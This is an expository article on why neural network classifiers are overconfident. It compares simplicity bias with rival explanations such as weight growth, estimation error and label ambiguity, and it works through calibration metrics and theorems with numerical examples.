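# Simplicity bias and rival explanations of overconfidence in neural networks

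## What the claim says and what its terms mean

A neural network that sorts inputs into classes returns a probability with each answer, and people often act on that probability. A hospital might send every scan below 90% to a radiologist and accept the network's answer for the rest. This fails if the network gives 99% to wrong answers, as neural networks often do, especially on inputs unlike their training data. One explanation for this overconfidence is simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on simple predictive features and ignore complex ones. Evidence in the complex features that should have lowered the probability then has no effect on it. Rival explanations attribute the overconfidence to the length of training, the network's behaviour far from its training data, the labels, or a change in the population after training.

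### Scores, probabilities and calibration

For each input, a classifier with K classes computes K raw scores, the logits z_1, …, z_K, which can take any value. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Confidence is the probability a network assigns to its top answer, usually the largest softmax output. Softmax probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves them unchanged. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives the leading class a probability of 0.88, a gap of 4 gives 0.982, and a gap of 8 gives 0.9997.

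Calibration is agreement between that number and the share of answers that turn out right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, state the condition this way: among all predictions with confidence p, a share p should be correct, so that 100 answers at 0.8 contain 80 right ones. No finite sample can check this at every value of p. The usual summary, expected calibration error (ECE), therefore sorts n predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins:

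ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |acc_m − conf_m|

Here n_m is the number of predictions in bin m, acc_m the share of them that are right, and conf_m their average confidence. For example, a network might make 600 predictions at confidence 0.9, with 480 right, and 400 at confidence 0.6, with 260 right. The gaps are then 0.10 and 0.05, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. This network is overconfident in the upper bin and underconfident in the lower one, but the ECE uses absolute gaps and so doesn't distinguish the two. Showing overconfidence therefore also requires the signed gap. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) lists the choice of bins as a source of bias in the measurement.

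The standard fix is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number T before the softmax. Engineers choose the T that minimises the average of −log(probability given to the correct label) on held-out data. A T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together and a T below 1 spreads them apart, but the order of the classes stays the same, so the network gives the same answers. Guo and colleagues used this method to cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

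Their finding that modern networks are overconfident is now partly out of date. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that as test images drift further from the training data, calibration error (ECE) grows in older models but falls in current-generation models, even though their accuracy falls too. This can happen, for example, when a network starts out underconfident and its accuracy falls towards its confidence. Since not every network is overconfident on all data, an explanation of overconfidence should also predict where it will be absent.

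### Three inputs on which "overconfident" means different things

A neural network is overconfident when its confidence is higher than the share of its answers that are right, or higher than the evidence warrants. These two criteria mostly agree on familiar inputs with clear labels, but they differ on the unfamiliar or ambiguous inputs that matter most here.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source than the training data. Some OOD inputs still have a right answer, such as a scan from a new hospital. The warranted confidence is then the network's accuracy on such scans, which is unknown until someone labels some of them. Other OOD inputs have no right answer among the network's classes. For example, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, trained small groups of networks to sort handwritten digits into three classes (1–3, 4–6 and 7–9) and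 then showed them zeros. Every answer is wrong, so accuracy is zero, but the highest of three softmax probabilities is always at least one third. Judged by accuracy, even a network that gave all three classes equal probability would count as overconfident. The sensible target for such inputs is an even spread, or perhaps the base rates of the classes.

Researchers often measure how well a network's uncertainty ranks inputs, rather than its level of confidence. They report the AUROC, which is the chance that a score ranks a random OOD input as more uncertain than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. A network with confidence 0.99 on every familiar input and 0.98 on every OOD input has a perfect AUROC, even though its confidence on the OOD inputs is far too high.

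A cue-conflict input combines features that agreed throughout training but now point to different labels. In a well-known example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), standard image networks answer "elephant" when shown a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture. If shape and texture were equally reliable in training, the evidence cancels, and the warranted output splits its probability between cat and elephant and leaves little for the other classes. Accuracy can't show whether a network's output is warranted, because it depends on which cue the experimenter has chosen as the label. The usual statistic, shape bias, avoids that choice. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) describes it as the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. It therefore ignores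 confidence and leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. A network that picks the shape 20 times in 100, the texture 30 times and something else 50 times scores 40%, with half its answers excluded.

The evidence in conflict images is also not always balanced. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the pasted texture carries colour and bits of outline with it, and that it fills the background as well as the object. A network that leans towards "elephant" may therefore be responding to the evidence in the image. Calling 95% confidence on a conflict image overconfident requires an argument that the two cues are equally strong in that image.

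A label-ambiguous input is one on which informed people disagree about the label. If 70 of 100 annotators say "malignant" and 30 say "benign", the warranted confidence in "malignant" is 0.70. But researchers typically measure calibration against the majority label. "Malignant" then counts as correct every time, so a classifier needs a confidence of 1.0 to be calibrated in the ordinary sense. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates the problem with sentence pairs, each judged by 100 people on whether the first sentence implies the second. A hypothetical classifier that reproduced the human shares exactly had an accuracy of 1.00 and an ECE of 0.25, which is worse than the ECE of 0.14 for a real language model with an accuracy of 0.74.

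Recalibrating against majority labels can then worsen calibration against the annotators' labels. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, built a toy problem with a cluster of points on which annotators split 70/30. Temperature scaling on the majority labels gave T = 0.62, which sharpens the probabilities. The ECE against majority labels fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, while the ECE against labels drawn from the annotators rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. More data of the same kind would remove doubt about an unfamiliar digit, but not doubt that comes from annotators disagreeing. If a study pools ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs, it will be hard to tell which failure the results show.

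### The causal claim

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) sets out the four-step argument that links simplicity bias to overconfidence.

1. Several features of the training inputs each predict the label. In sorting white swans from bears, colour works for nearly every picture (polar bears aside) and so does shape.
2. Training selects the simplest of these features.
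3. The output becomes invariant to the rest: altering them leaves the logits where they were.
4. When an ignored feature contradicts the simple one, the logits therefore don't move, and confidence stays as high as on an ordinary input.

Few dispute that training inputs offer several usable features. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with images of stars and moons in which shape, the number of white pixels and position in the frame each identify the class. A standard network learned to use position. Testing it on more images of the same kind could not have revealed this, because all three rules give the same answers on those images. A low ECE on familiar data is therefore no evidence about which feature the network uses.

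The selection step depends on what "simple" means. Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from that feature alone. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) instead uses description length, the size of the shortest encoding of the rule together with the labels it leaves unexplained, and concludes that the preferred feature changes with the amount of training data. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) collects cases in which networks favour a feature that is no more predictive than its competitor, or even less predictive. In all three accounts, predictive power alone doesn't decide which feature a network prefers, but it clearly matters. In the experiments of *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), networks exposed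 to a highly predictive texture early in training often failed when the texture later conflicted with the object or disappeared. They did better on conflicts when the same texture had been visible but less predictive.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably outside it. Some simple features are reliable everywhere, and some shortcuts are complex, so the two terms are not interchangeable. Under the causal claim, simplicity bias does harm when the simple feature is also a shortcut.

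Invariance is the most demanding step. Shah and colleagues found complete invariance in datasets they had built for their experiments, even in one where the simple feature could predict only 95% of the labels and each complex feature could predict all of them. On real images, invariance can be partial. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained networks to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in chest X-rays, using data in which 75% of the diseased patients had a chest drain and 75% of the healthy ones did not. A drain treats the disease but is not itself a sign of it. On test cases that reversed this pattern, one such network ranked a diseased patient above a healthy one only 23% of the time. Recalibrating its scores separately for images with and without a drain, without retraining, raised the figure to 73%. This could not have happened if the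 scores had depended only on the drain, so the network must have kept some diagnostic information that the drain had outweighed.

The last step also assumes a standard for confidence, which Shah and colleagues state as ideally having "high confidence only if all predictive features agree". This is too strict as a general rule. Suppose one feature predicts the class correctly 99% of the time and another 60%, their errors are independent, and the two classes are equally common. When the features conflict, the class predicted by the stronger one still has a probability of 0.985. Disagreement should lower confidence a lot only when the conflicting features are about equally reliable.

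Simplicity bias also probably doesn't explain most of the overconfidence that Guo and colleagues measured, although Shah and colleagues suggest that their mechanism mirrors it. Guo and colleagues tested on images from the same source as the training images, where cues should conflict about as rarely as they did in training, so simplicity bias would have few opportunities to cause overconfidence.

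### A network with two features

A small example separates the effect of simplicity bias on confidence from the effects of other causes. It has two classes, A and B, and two features, each coded +1 when it points to A and −1 when it points to B. In the training data, both features always match the label. The network multiplies the features by weights w_1 and w_2, and the sum w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 is the logit of A minus the logit of B. We call the first feature the simple one, but nothing in the arithmetic makes it simpler, so the example assumes that the selection between features has already happened in training.

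A network with weights (4, 0) uses only the simple feature, and one with weights (2, 2) uses both features equally. The table gives each network's probability of A with these weights and with all weights doubled.

| Input | (4, 0) | (2, 2) | (8, 0) | (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1): features agree | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.9997 | 0.9997 |
| (1, −1): features conflict | 0.982 | 0.5 | 0.9997 | 0.5 |
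| (0, 1): simple feature missing | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.982 |

On every input that resembles the training data, the networks (4, 0) and (2, 2) give the same answers with the same confidence, so they also have the same loss and ECE. They differ only when the two features conflict or the simple feature is missing. The biased network, (4, 0), is more confident than (2, 2) when the simple feature is misleading and less confident when it is missing.

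Doubling the weights, by contrast, raises 0.982 to 0.9997 and leaves every 0.5 unchanged. Simplicity bias governs which features the model uses, while the size of the weights governs how extreme the resulting probability is. Temperature scaling changes only the size. With T = 2 it turns (8, 0) back into (4, 0), but no temperature turns (4, 0) into (2, 2). Lowering the probability for the conflict input to 0.6 would take a T of about 10, which would also lower the probability for the ordinary input (1, 1) to 0.6.

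The training data contain no conflicts between the cues, so the case for 0.5 on a conflict rests on having no reason to favour either cue. Bayes' rule would give the same probabilities as the weights (2, 2) if the cues were independent, each right 88% of the time, and the classes were equally common, but such cues would disagree on about a fifth of the training inputs. If the second feature is the real mark of the class and the first is an accident of how somebody collected the data, the right answer is B, and a probability of 0.982 for A strongly favours the wrong class.

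The prediction of low confidence for a missing-cue input, one that lacks the feature the network relies on, holds only if absence registers as zero, which it often doesn't. In Kina and Petersen's data, most patients without a drain were healthy, so the lack of a drain was itself informative. Absence then acts like −1, and the network with weights (4, 0) has a confidence of 0.982 in B for the input (−1, 1). Accordingly, Kina and Petersen found predicted risks that were too high for patients with a drain and too low for patients without one. They call the second group "underconfident" because they use confidence to mean the predicted risk of disease, but a very low predicted risk is a very confident prediction that the patient is healthy.

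Wimmer and colleagues' results on zeros look like another exception. In one version of their experiment, the colour of the whole training image indicated its class, while the test zeros were original images, apparently with no such colour. The networks in a group still gave near-certain answers that contradicted one another on most of the zeros. When networks were trained without the colour cue, confidence and disagreement varied from image to image. Each network trained with the cue seems to have mapped "no colour" to some class. Low confidence on inputs that lack the cue would therefore support simplicity bias, but high confidence doesn't refute it until someone has checked how the network represents the cue's absence.

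Conflict and absence also need separate tests because the results can differ on which feature a network relies on. Tests with conflict images had found that standard convolutional networks favor texture. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs. One of these networks kept 80% of its accuracy when they suppressed texture, but only 28% when they scrambled the picture finely enough to destroy local shape.

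### The rival causes

Several other mechanisms could produce high confidence in wrong answers without any preference for simple features. Once a network classifies its training set correctly, further training can still lower the loss by making the weights larger and the probabilities more extreme, as Guo and colleagues observed. In a network built from linear pieces, the gaps between logits can keep growing as an input moves away from the training data, whichever features the network uses. Feature overlap occurs when an unfamiliar input and a training input receive nearly the same internal representation, so the network is about as confident on one as on the other. Training-data artefacts, such as majority-vote labels, labelling mistakes and unequal class sizes, can make a network more confident than the task warrants. Calibration drift occurs after deployment, when the population changes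 (for example, a disease becomes rarer) but the model stays fixed.

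## Theory: why training favours simple features

Several groups have proved that gradient descent makes small networks rely on a simple feature and neglect complex ones. Their proofs use different definitions of "simple" and different mechanisms, and they establish much more about which features a network uses than about how confident it is.

### What counts as simple

Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by counting the straight pieces in the decision boundary. For the simplest features, positive examples have high values and negative examples have low ones, so one threshold separates them. In a three-slab feature, the negative examples lie in the middle and the positive ones on both sides, so separating them takes two thresholds. A feature with k alternating slabs takes k − 1 thresholds.

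Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, define simplicity bias as a property of the trained network. A network has this bias if its output depends almost entirely on a projection of the input onto a few dimensions, so that replacing the rest of the input with values from another input barely changes the output. A second model trained without those few dimensions must also reach high accuracy, which excludes networks that merely ignore noise. The definition doesn't rank features by simplicity, so given one linear and one three-slab coordinate, a network that used only the three-slab coordinate would also satisfy it.

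In this literature, "frequency" can describe either a function or an image. A low-frequency function has an output that changes slowly as the input changes, and *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba et al., 2020) cites several studies in which networks learned such functions first. In an image, a smooth sky is low-frequency and fine fur is high-frequency.

The fourth definition is the description length used in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. Leaving out a term that is the same for every rule, the expected cost of describing N training labels with rule p is

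cost(p) = L(p) + N × D(p)

L(p) is the length of the rule in bits, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits needed to encode each label using the rule instead of the true probabilities. A longer but more predictive rule gives a shorter total description once the number of examples, N, exceeds the difference in length divided by the bits saved per label. If the longer rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.1 bits per label, it gives the shorter total above 20,000 examples.

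These definitions can disagree about the same feature. Suppose every image of one class carries a faint checkerboard with squares one pixel wide. A weighted sum of the pixels detects it, so it needs only one straight piece, one dimension and a short description, but it has the highest frequency an image pattern can have. The definitions also disagree about the test images in the compression study, which are coloured handwritten digits with a watermark in the last column of pixels. Each watermark is one of a fixed set of random patterns. If there are fewer patterns than pixels in the column, one straight boundary can usually separate them however they are labelled. The watermark is then as simple as possible by Shah and colleagues' count, but its description length grows with the number of patterns because the network has to memorise them. We can therefore test the claim that a network chose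 "the simplest feature" only after choosing a definition.

The compression study tested its definition by predicting how much training data networks would need before they switched features. The predictions had a correlation of 0.976 with the observed switching points. With more data, networks switched from colour to digit shape in one set of experiments and from digit shape to a watermark in another. In the second case, simplicity bias had kept networks from relying on the watermark, which was an unreliable cue.

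To estimate a rule's description length, the researchers trained networks on data in which only one feature predicted the label and measured how quickly the networks learned. "Simple" therefore means "learned from few examples", and part of the finding is that networks rely more on the features they learn quickly in isolation. Description length also depends on the learner, so pretraining can turn a complex feature into a simple one.

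### A proof for one linear and one three-slab feature

Theorem 1 of Shah and colleagues concerns data with d coordinates and labels y = ±1. The first coordinate equals y. The second is 0 for negative examples, and −1 or +1 with equal chance for positive ones. Either coordinate alone predicts the label perfectly, and the remaining d − 2 coordinates are random noise. The network has one hidden layer of k units:

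f(x) = Σ_j v_j × max(0, Σ_i w_ij x_i)

The output weights v_j stay fixed at +1/√k or −1/√k, and gradient descent adjusts only the w_ij, which start very small. The loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), which is zero once the score f(x) has the right sign and a size of at least 1. After a single pass over the data in a few large batches, the network has almost no test error, and with high probability each hidden unit has weights of these sizes:

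| Coordinate | Size of the weight |
|---|---|
| Linear | close to 2/√k |
| Three-slab | at most about 1/(√(dk) log d) |
| All noise coordinates together | at most about 1/(√k log d) |

The linear weight is at least about √d times the three-slab weight. If we spread the noise bound evenly over the d − 2 noise coordinates, each gets about 1/(√(dk) log d). This is also the bound for the three-slab coordinate, even though that coordinate is perfectly predictive.

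In the proof, y f(x) stays below 1 for every example throughout the pass, so all examples count equally in the gradient. The gradient for a weight then depends on the average of y × x_i over the examples that activate its unit. For the linear coordinate this product is always 1, so the weight grows steadily. For the three-slab coordinate it is 0 on negative examples and equally often −1 and +1 on positive ones, so the contributions nearly cancel. They would cancel less if the unit responded more to positive examples on one side than on the other, but that would require the unit to already have a sizeable three-slab weight.

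This result describes a limit. Taken literally, the proof's conditions require more input coordinates than any real dataset has, but Shah and colleagues also found the same preference in experiments with ordinary networks.

Morwani and colleagues cover a much wider family of data. The coordinates must be independent given the label. Exactly one, the linear coordinate, must separate the classes with a single threshold, and at least one other must separate them in a more complex way. They also use cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which is −log of the probability given to the correct label. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, they prove that if training converges (and some technical conditions hold), the resulting classifier depends only on the linear coordinate, no matter how many complex features are available. They also found experimentally that networks trained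 on real photographs depended on a low-dimensional projection of the input.

The limit in Morwani and colleagues' analysis is a maximum-margin classifier. This is compatible with Shah and colleagues' argument that simplicity bias reduces the margin, because the two groups measure different margins. Shah and colleagues measure the distance in input space from the decision boundary to the nearest example, which would increase if the network used more features. Morwani and colleagues use the smallest value of y f(x) on the data, for a network whose weights have a fixed overall size. A network can maximise this value while the distance in input space stays small.

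### Gradient starvation

A different mechanism, *gradient starvation*, takes effect once the network has begun to fit the data. A feature that has already lowered the loss leaves little gradient for learning the others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases where frequent features slow down the learning of rare ones, and Pezeshki and colleagues extended it to features of different strength. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient from an example is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label, so the gradient shrinks as the first feature raises p.

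1. At the start p is about 0.5, and every predictive feature receives gradient.
2. The weight on the strongest feature grows fastest, which raises p.
3. When p reaches 0.99, the example supplies a fiftieth of the gradient it supplied at the start.
4. The weights on the other features now barely grow, even if those features predict the label equally well.

The two-feature network from the previous section illustrates this. Suppose we code the simple feature as ±3 and the complex one as ±1, and both match the label on every training example. The training objective is the average cross-entropy plus a weight-decay penalty of 0.005 × (w_1² + w_2²). At the optimum, the simple feature contributes 900 × (1 − p) to the logit gap and the complex one contributes 100 × (1 − p). Solving for p gives contributions of 4.72 and 0.52. If we remove the simple feature and train again, the complex feature contributes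 3.36, so the simple feature had cut its contribution by about 85%. When the two features conflict, the logit gap is 4.72 − 0.52 = 4.20, and the network still predicts the simple feature's class with a confidence of 0.985.

In a related result, Pezeshki and colleagues prove that when two features overlap slightly in the examples where they occur, increasing the strength of the stronger feature lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one. The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size. It also assumes a network so wide that its output is approximately linear in its parameters. The internal features of such a network hardly change during training, whereas Morwani and colleagues note that practical networks do learn their features.

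The theorem also concerns a feature's strength rather than its simplicity. In the example above, the "simple" feature dominated because its values were three times as large, and a complex feature with large values would have dominated too. The claim that training favours simple features also relies on the separate finding that networks learn low-frequency functions first, which suggests that simple features are usually the strong ones.

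A slight change in the data can change which features a network uses. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units on two interlocking crescents of points. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network used both axes. When they shifted the crescents slightly so that a straight line could separate them, the network used only the horizontal axis, and neither longer training nor the usual regularisation methods changed this.

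In Theorem 1, the three-slab feature falls behind because its gradients cancel. Starvation can't be the mechanism there, because every example contributes a full-strength gradient until the end of the pass. In an ordinary training run, cancellation could hold back the complex feature early on, and starvation could keep it small afterwards.

### Data that no straight line separates

Most of these proofs need a feature that separates the classes with a straight boundary. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, drop that requirement for networks that start with very small weights. At first the output is close to zero on every input, so the hidden units don't influence one another. Some units turn towards the few directions in which a single unit's output best matches the labels, while the rest stay negligibly small. These directions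 depend on the data, not on the number of units. The units keep their directions as their weights grow to ordinary size, so a network with thousands of units behaves like one with only a few.

The analysis follows training to its end only for a particular pattern of data. Positive examples cluster around two opposite points on one axis and negative examples around two opposite points on another, so no straight line separates the two classes. The units of a wide network then end up aligned with only four directions, provided that a four-unit network converges to a particular solution. Simulations and a partial argument support this assumption, but the analysis doesn't prove it. When a network with 4,096 units was trained on such data, nearly all the units aligned with four directions. Four directions are enough for this task, so the bias does no harm here, but it would if a discarded direction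 became useful later.

Tsoy and Konstantinov looked for that harm in images that stacked a handwritten digit on a photograph, with digit and photograph always matched during training. They took the network's internal features at different points in training and fitted a new linear classifier to recognise the photographs when the digits were random. Accuracy peaked at about 45%, then fell by about 8 percentage points between epochs 64 and 256 (an epoch is one pass over the training data). A network trained on the photographs alone reached about 90%. When they removed the penalty on large weights in the new classifier, accuracy no longer fell, but the classifier needed much larger weights. The features apparently still contained the information about the photographs, but in a weaker form, much as Kina and Petersen's X-ray network had kept diagnostic information that the chest drain outweighed.

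### Measuring the bias in large image models

None of these theorems applies to a large pretrained network, so researchers have tried to measure its simplicity bias directly. One method blends one image into another in small steps and adds up the changes in a logit, with a smaller total counting as simpler. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) points out that this measure does not distinguish a simple function from one with small outputs. Halving all the logits would halve the measured complexity without changing any predicted class.

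They instead blend only the low-frequency or only the high-frequency part of the images, and divide the logit's sensitivity to the low-frequency blend by its sensitivity to the high-frequency blend. A higher ratio indicates a stronger simplicity bias. Temperature scaling leaves the ratio unchanged, so it measures simplicity bias separately from confidence. They applied the ratio to CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI trained to match images with text. Making the activation function (the nonlinear step between layers) smoother in a 50-layer version raised the ratio from 1.59 to 2.42, while the older measure stayed between 0.31 and 0.32.

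The ratio doesn't seem to be a stable property of an architecture. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the reported sensitivities give about 0.8 for the 50-layer network and 1.1 for a 101-layer one before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on the same dataset, the order reverses, to 1.59 for the 50-layer network and 0.57 for the deeper one. A stronger bias also doesn't consistently help or hurt accuracy. With a smoother activation function, the 50-layer network's accuracy rose from 90.2% to 92.3% on a newer version of the CIFAR-10 test, but fell from 41.2% to 26.6% under a standard adversarial attack (small image changes computed to cause errors). The ratio also can't show whether a network relies on one low-frequency feature, such as background colour, and ignores another, such as the object's outline, which is the kind of neglect the causal claim depends on.

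### What follows for confidence

The theorems support the invariance step of the causal claim. In the data of Theorem 1, we can create a conflict by taking a positive example and setting its three-slab coordinate to 0, the value for negative examples. The bounds on the weights imply that the score changes by at most about 1/(√d log d), or roughly 0.001 for 10,000 coordinates, ignoring constant factors. The network's confidence is therefore nearly the same on the conflicting example as on the original.

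But Theorem 1 doesn't determine that confidence, because hinge loss doesn't produce probabilities. Even with unlimited data, the score that minimises it is +1 whenever the positive class is more likely, whether its probability is 0.6 or 0.99. Calibration is therefore undefined for this network. If we treated its score as a gap between two logits, the network would be underconfident on ordinary inputs. The theorem's training run ends while y f(x) is still below 1 for every training example, so no correct answer on those examples would get a probability above 0.73, although the network is almost always right.

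Cross-entropy lets the scores be read as probabilities, but the theorem of Morwani and colleagues determines only the relative sizes of the weights. For data whose linear coordinate is at least 1 from the threshold, their limiting classifier gives the nearest examples a score of about 0.35, or a probability of 0.59. Multiplying every score by 10 raises that probability to 0.97, and the theorem describes both networks equally well. Starvation doesn't determine the overall size of the scores either. In the example with weight decay, a penalty ten times as large keeps the ratio of the two contributions at 9 to 1 but lowers the confidence on a conflict from 0.985 to 0.936. Pezeshki and colleagues warn that a starved network can be highly confident on inputs that are improbable under the training distribution, but they base this on their two-dimensional example, not their theorem.

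The compression account comes closest to predicting a specific confidence level, because the code length of the labels under a rule is the rule's cross-entropy. Among rules that use only colour, the one with the shortest code for the labels gives each label a probability equal to its true frequency for that colour. If colour matches the label in 90% of the training examples, the rule's confidence is 0.9, which is perfectly calibrated on data with the same pattern. If the pattern reverses after training, its confidence stays at 0.9 while its accuracy falls to 10%. Reliance on colour alone explains that gap, but if a real network's confidence is 0.99, the increase from 0.9 to 0.99 needs another explanation.

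## Theory: overconfidence that needs no simplicity bias

A classifier can become overconfident without simplicity bias. This can happen because training keeps enlarging its weights, because it estimates many weights from limited data, or because an input lies far outside the range of the training data. Researchers have proved all three results without assuming a preference for simple features.

### Weights that keep growing

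Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, analysed linear classifiers whose training data a straight boundary can separate perfectly. With cross-entropy loss, such a classifier has no best set of weights. Once it gets every training example right, doubling all its weights doubles every gap between logits and lowers the loss further, so the loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit. After t steps of gradient descent, the weights are

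w(t) = u log t + ρ(t)

Here u is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 in favour of its own label. Its decision boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset, so the direction of the weights settles while their length keeps increasing. Late in training, the predicted labels therefore hardly change, but the probabilities become more extreme.

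Consider a test input on the wrong side of this boundary, half as far from it as the nearest training examples. If we ignore the remainder, the nearest training examples have a score of log t and the test input has a score of half that for the wrong class:

| Steps | Confidence on the nearest training examples | Confidence in the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.909 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 0.990 |
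| 1,000,000 | 0.999999 | 0.999 |

The theorem covers deep networks only in special cases, for example when training adjusts a single layer and the other units have stopped switching on and off. But Soudry and colleagues observed the same pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs without regularisation. Between epochs 2,000 and 4,000, its error on validation images stayed at 8.9%, while its average cross-entropy on them rose from 1.01 to 1.18. If nearly all of that final loss came from the wrong answers, the loss averaged about 13 per wrong answer, which corresponds to giving the correct class a probability of about two in a million.

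Soudry and colleagues argue that a rising validation loss doesn't mean the model is getting worse, and they recommend using the error rate to decide when to stop training. This is reasonable advice for someone who only needs the model's answers, but the model has become worse for anyone who acts on its probabilities.

High confidence is warranted if the classes are separable and the classifier has found the right boundary. Weight growth causes overconfidence when the classifier makes errors that its training data don't reveal. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) study a case in which errors are unavoidable because the labels are partly random. The model has more parameters than examples, so it can fit even the randomness. They prove that if training stops at the right time, the predicted probabilities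 approach the true ones as the number of examples grows. If training continues to convergence, confidence approaches 1 on almost every input, even though the noise makes a fixed share of the answers wrong. The ideal stopping time in the proof depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice, so engineers have to choose a stopping time using held-out data.

Training for too long can also push the weights in a worse direction. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of these problems, any classifier that fits all the training labels needs exponentially many examples to get close to the lowest possible error rate, while early stopping needs only polynomially many. Temperature scaling wouldn't remove these extra errors, though it could correct an overtrained classifier's confidence.

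Weight growth can also turn a slight preference between features into high confidence. In the two-feature network from earlier, weights of (2.2, 1.8) give a confidence of only 0.60 when the features conflict. If training multiplies both weights by 10, that confidence rises to 0.982, the same as in the network with weights (4, 0), which ignores the second feature. High confidence on conflicts therefore does not by itself show that a network ignores one of the features.

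### Too few examples per weight

Weights grow without limit only if the model can separate the training data perfectly. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, prove that overconfidence also occurs when the model cannot separate the data, the examples far outnumber the weights, and the model has exactly the right form.

Their model is logistic regression, which computes a score w · x and converts it into a probability with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This is the same as softmax with two classes. Each input x consists of d independent, normally distributed numbers, and its label is 1 with probability σ(w* · x), where w* are the true weights. Logistic regression on n such examples, without regularisation, gives estimated weights ŵ. Among inputs to which the model gives probability p, the difference between p and the true share of 1s is

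gap(p) = p − E[σ(a s + b Z)]

- s is the score that corresponds to p
- a = (‖w*‖ / ‖ŵ‖) × cos θ, where θ is the angle between the true and estimated weights
- b = ‖w*‖ × sin θ
- Z is a standard normal variable, and E is the average over it

When the model computes a score of s, the true score is a × s on average, with a standard deviation of b because the estimated weights miss part of the true direction. Both the scaling and the variation cause overconfidence. The estimated weights are too long and point in a slightly wrong direction, so a is below 1. The variation lowers the average probability because σ flattens out at high scores, where an increase in the true score raises the probability by less than an equal decrease lowers it.

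Bai and colleagues prove that when d and n are both large and d/n is small, the gap is positive for every p between 0.5 and 1 and roughly proportional to d/n. For example, suppose the true weights have length 1 and the model estimates 100 weights from 2,000 examples. Their approximations give estimated weights of length 1.16 at an angle of about 25° to the true ones, so a is 0.78 and b is 0.42. A stated probability of 90% corresponds to a score of 2.20, but the true score averages only 1.71. That average alone would give a probability of 84.7%, but variation in the true score lowers it to 83.9%, so answers with a stated confidence of 90% are right about 84% of the time. With 10,000 examples, they would be right 88.7% of the time. In simulations with 100 features, the measured gaps matched the theory almost exactly.

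The overconfidence here comes entirely from errors in estimating the weights. Simplicity bias can't be responsible, because the true probabilities depend on the inputs only through a linear score, so there is no complex feature for the model to fail to learn.

The theorem depends on the number of features growing with the number of examples. If the number of features stays fixed, classical statistics predicts that the gap is about as likely to be negative as positive once there are enough examples. The theorem also excludes regularisation, which usually reduces the gap by shrinking the weights.

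Bai and colleagues also fitted logistic regression to 25,000 photographs from five CIFAR-10 classes. It was overconfident both on the real labels and on artificial labels drawn from a logistic model. The model had the right form for the artificial labels, so a wrong choice of model can't explain the overconfidence on them. However, each photograph has 3,072 pixel values, so a five-class model has 15,360 weights, with fewer than two photographs per weight. This is far from the data-rich setting of the theorem.

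The result also depends on the shape of the function that turns scores into probabilities, which Bai and colleagues call the activation. They generalise the theorem to other S-shaped activations, each with a matching loss. Wherever the activation is concave (curves downwards), the classifier is overconfident at the corresponding probability. Every S-shaped activation levels off as it approaches 1, so it must be concave somewhere, and no activation can make the classifier underconfident at every probability.

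A classifier can be underconfident at some probabilities. Bai and colleagues construct an activation that equals 1/2 + (z − sin z)/(4π) for scores between −2π and 2π, 0 below that range and 1 above it. This function curves upwards for scores between 0 and π, so variation in the true score raises the average probability there. But this effect outweighs the other source of error only at very small scores, and in simulations the classifier was underconfident only for probabilities between 0.50 and 0.51.

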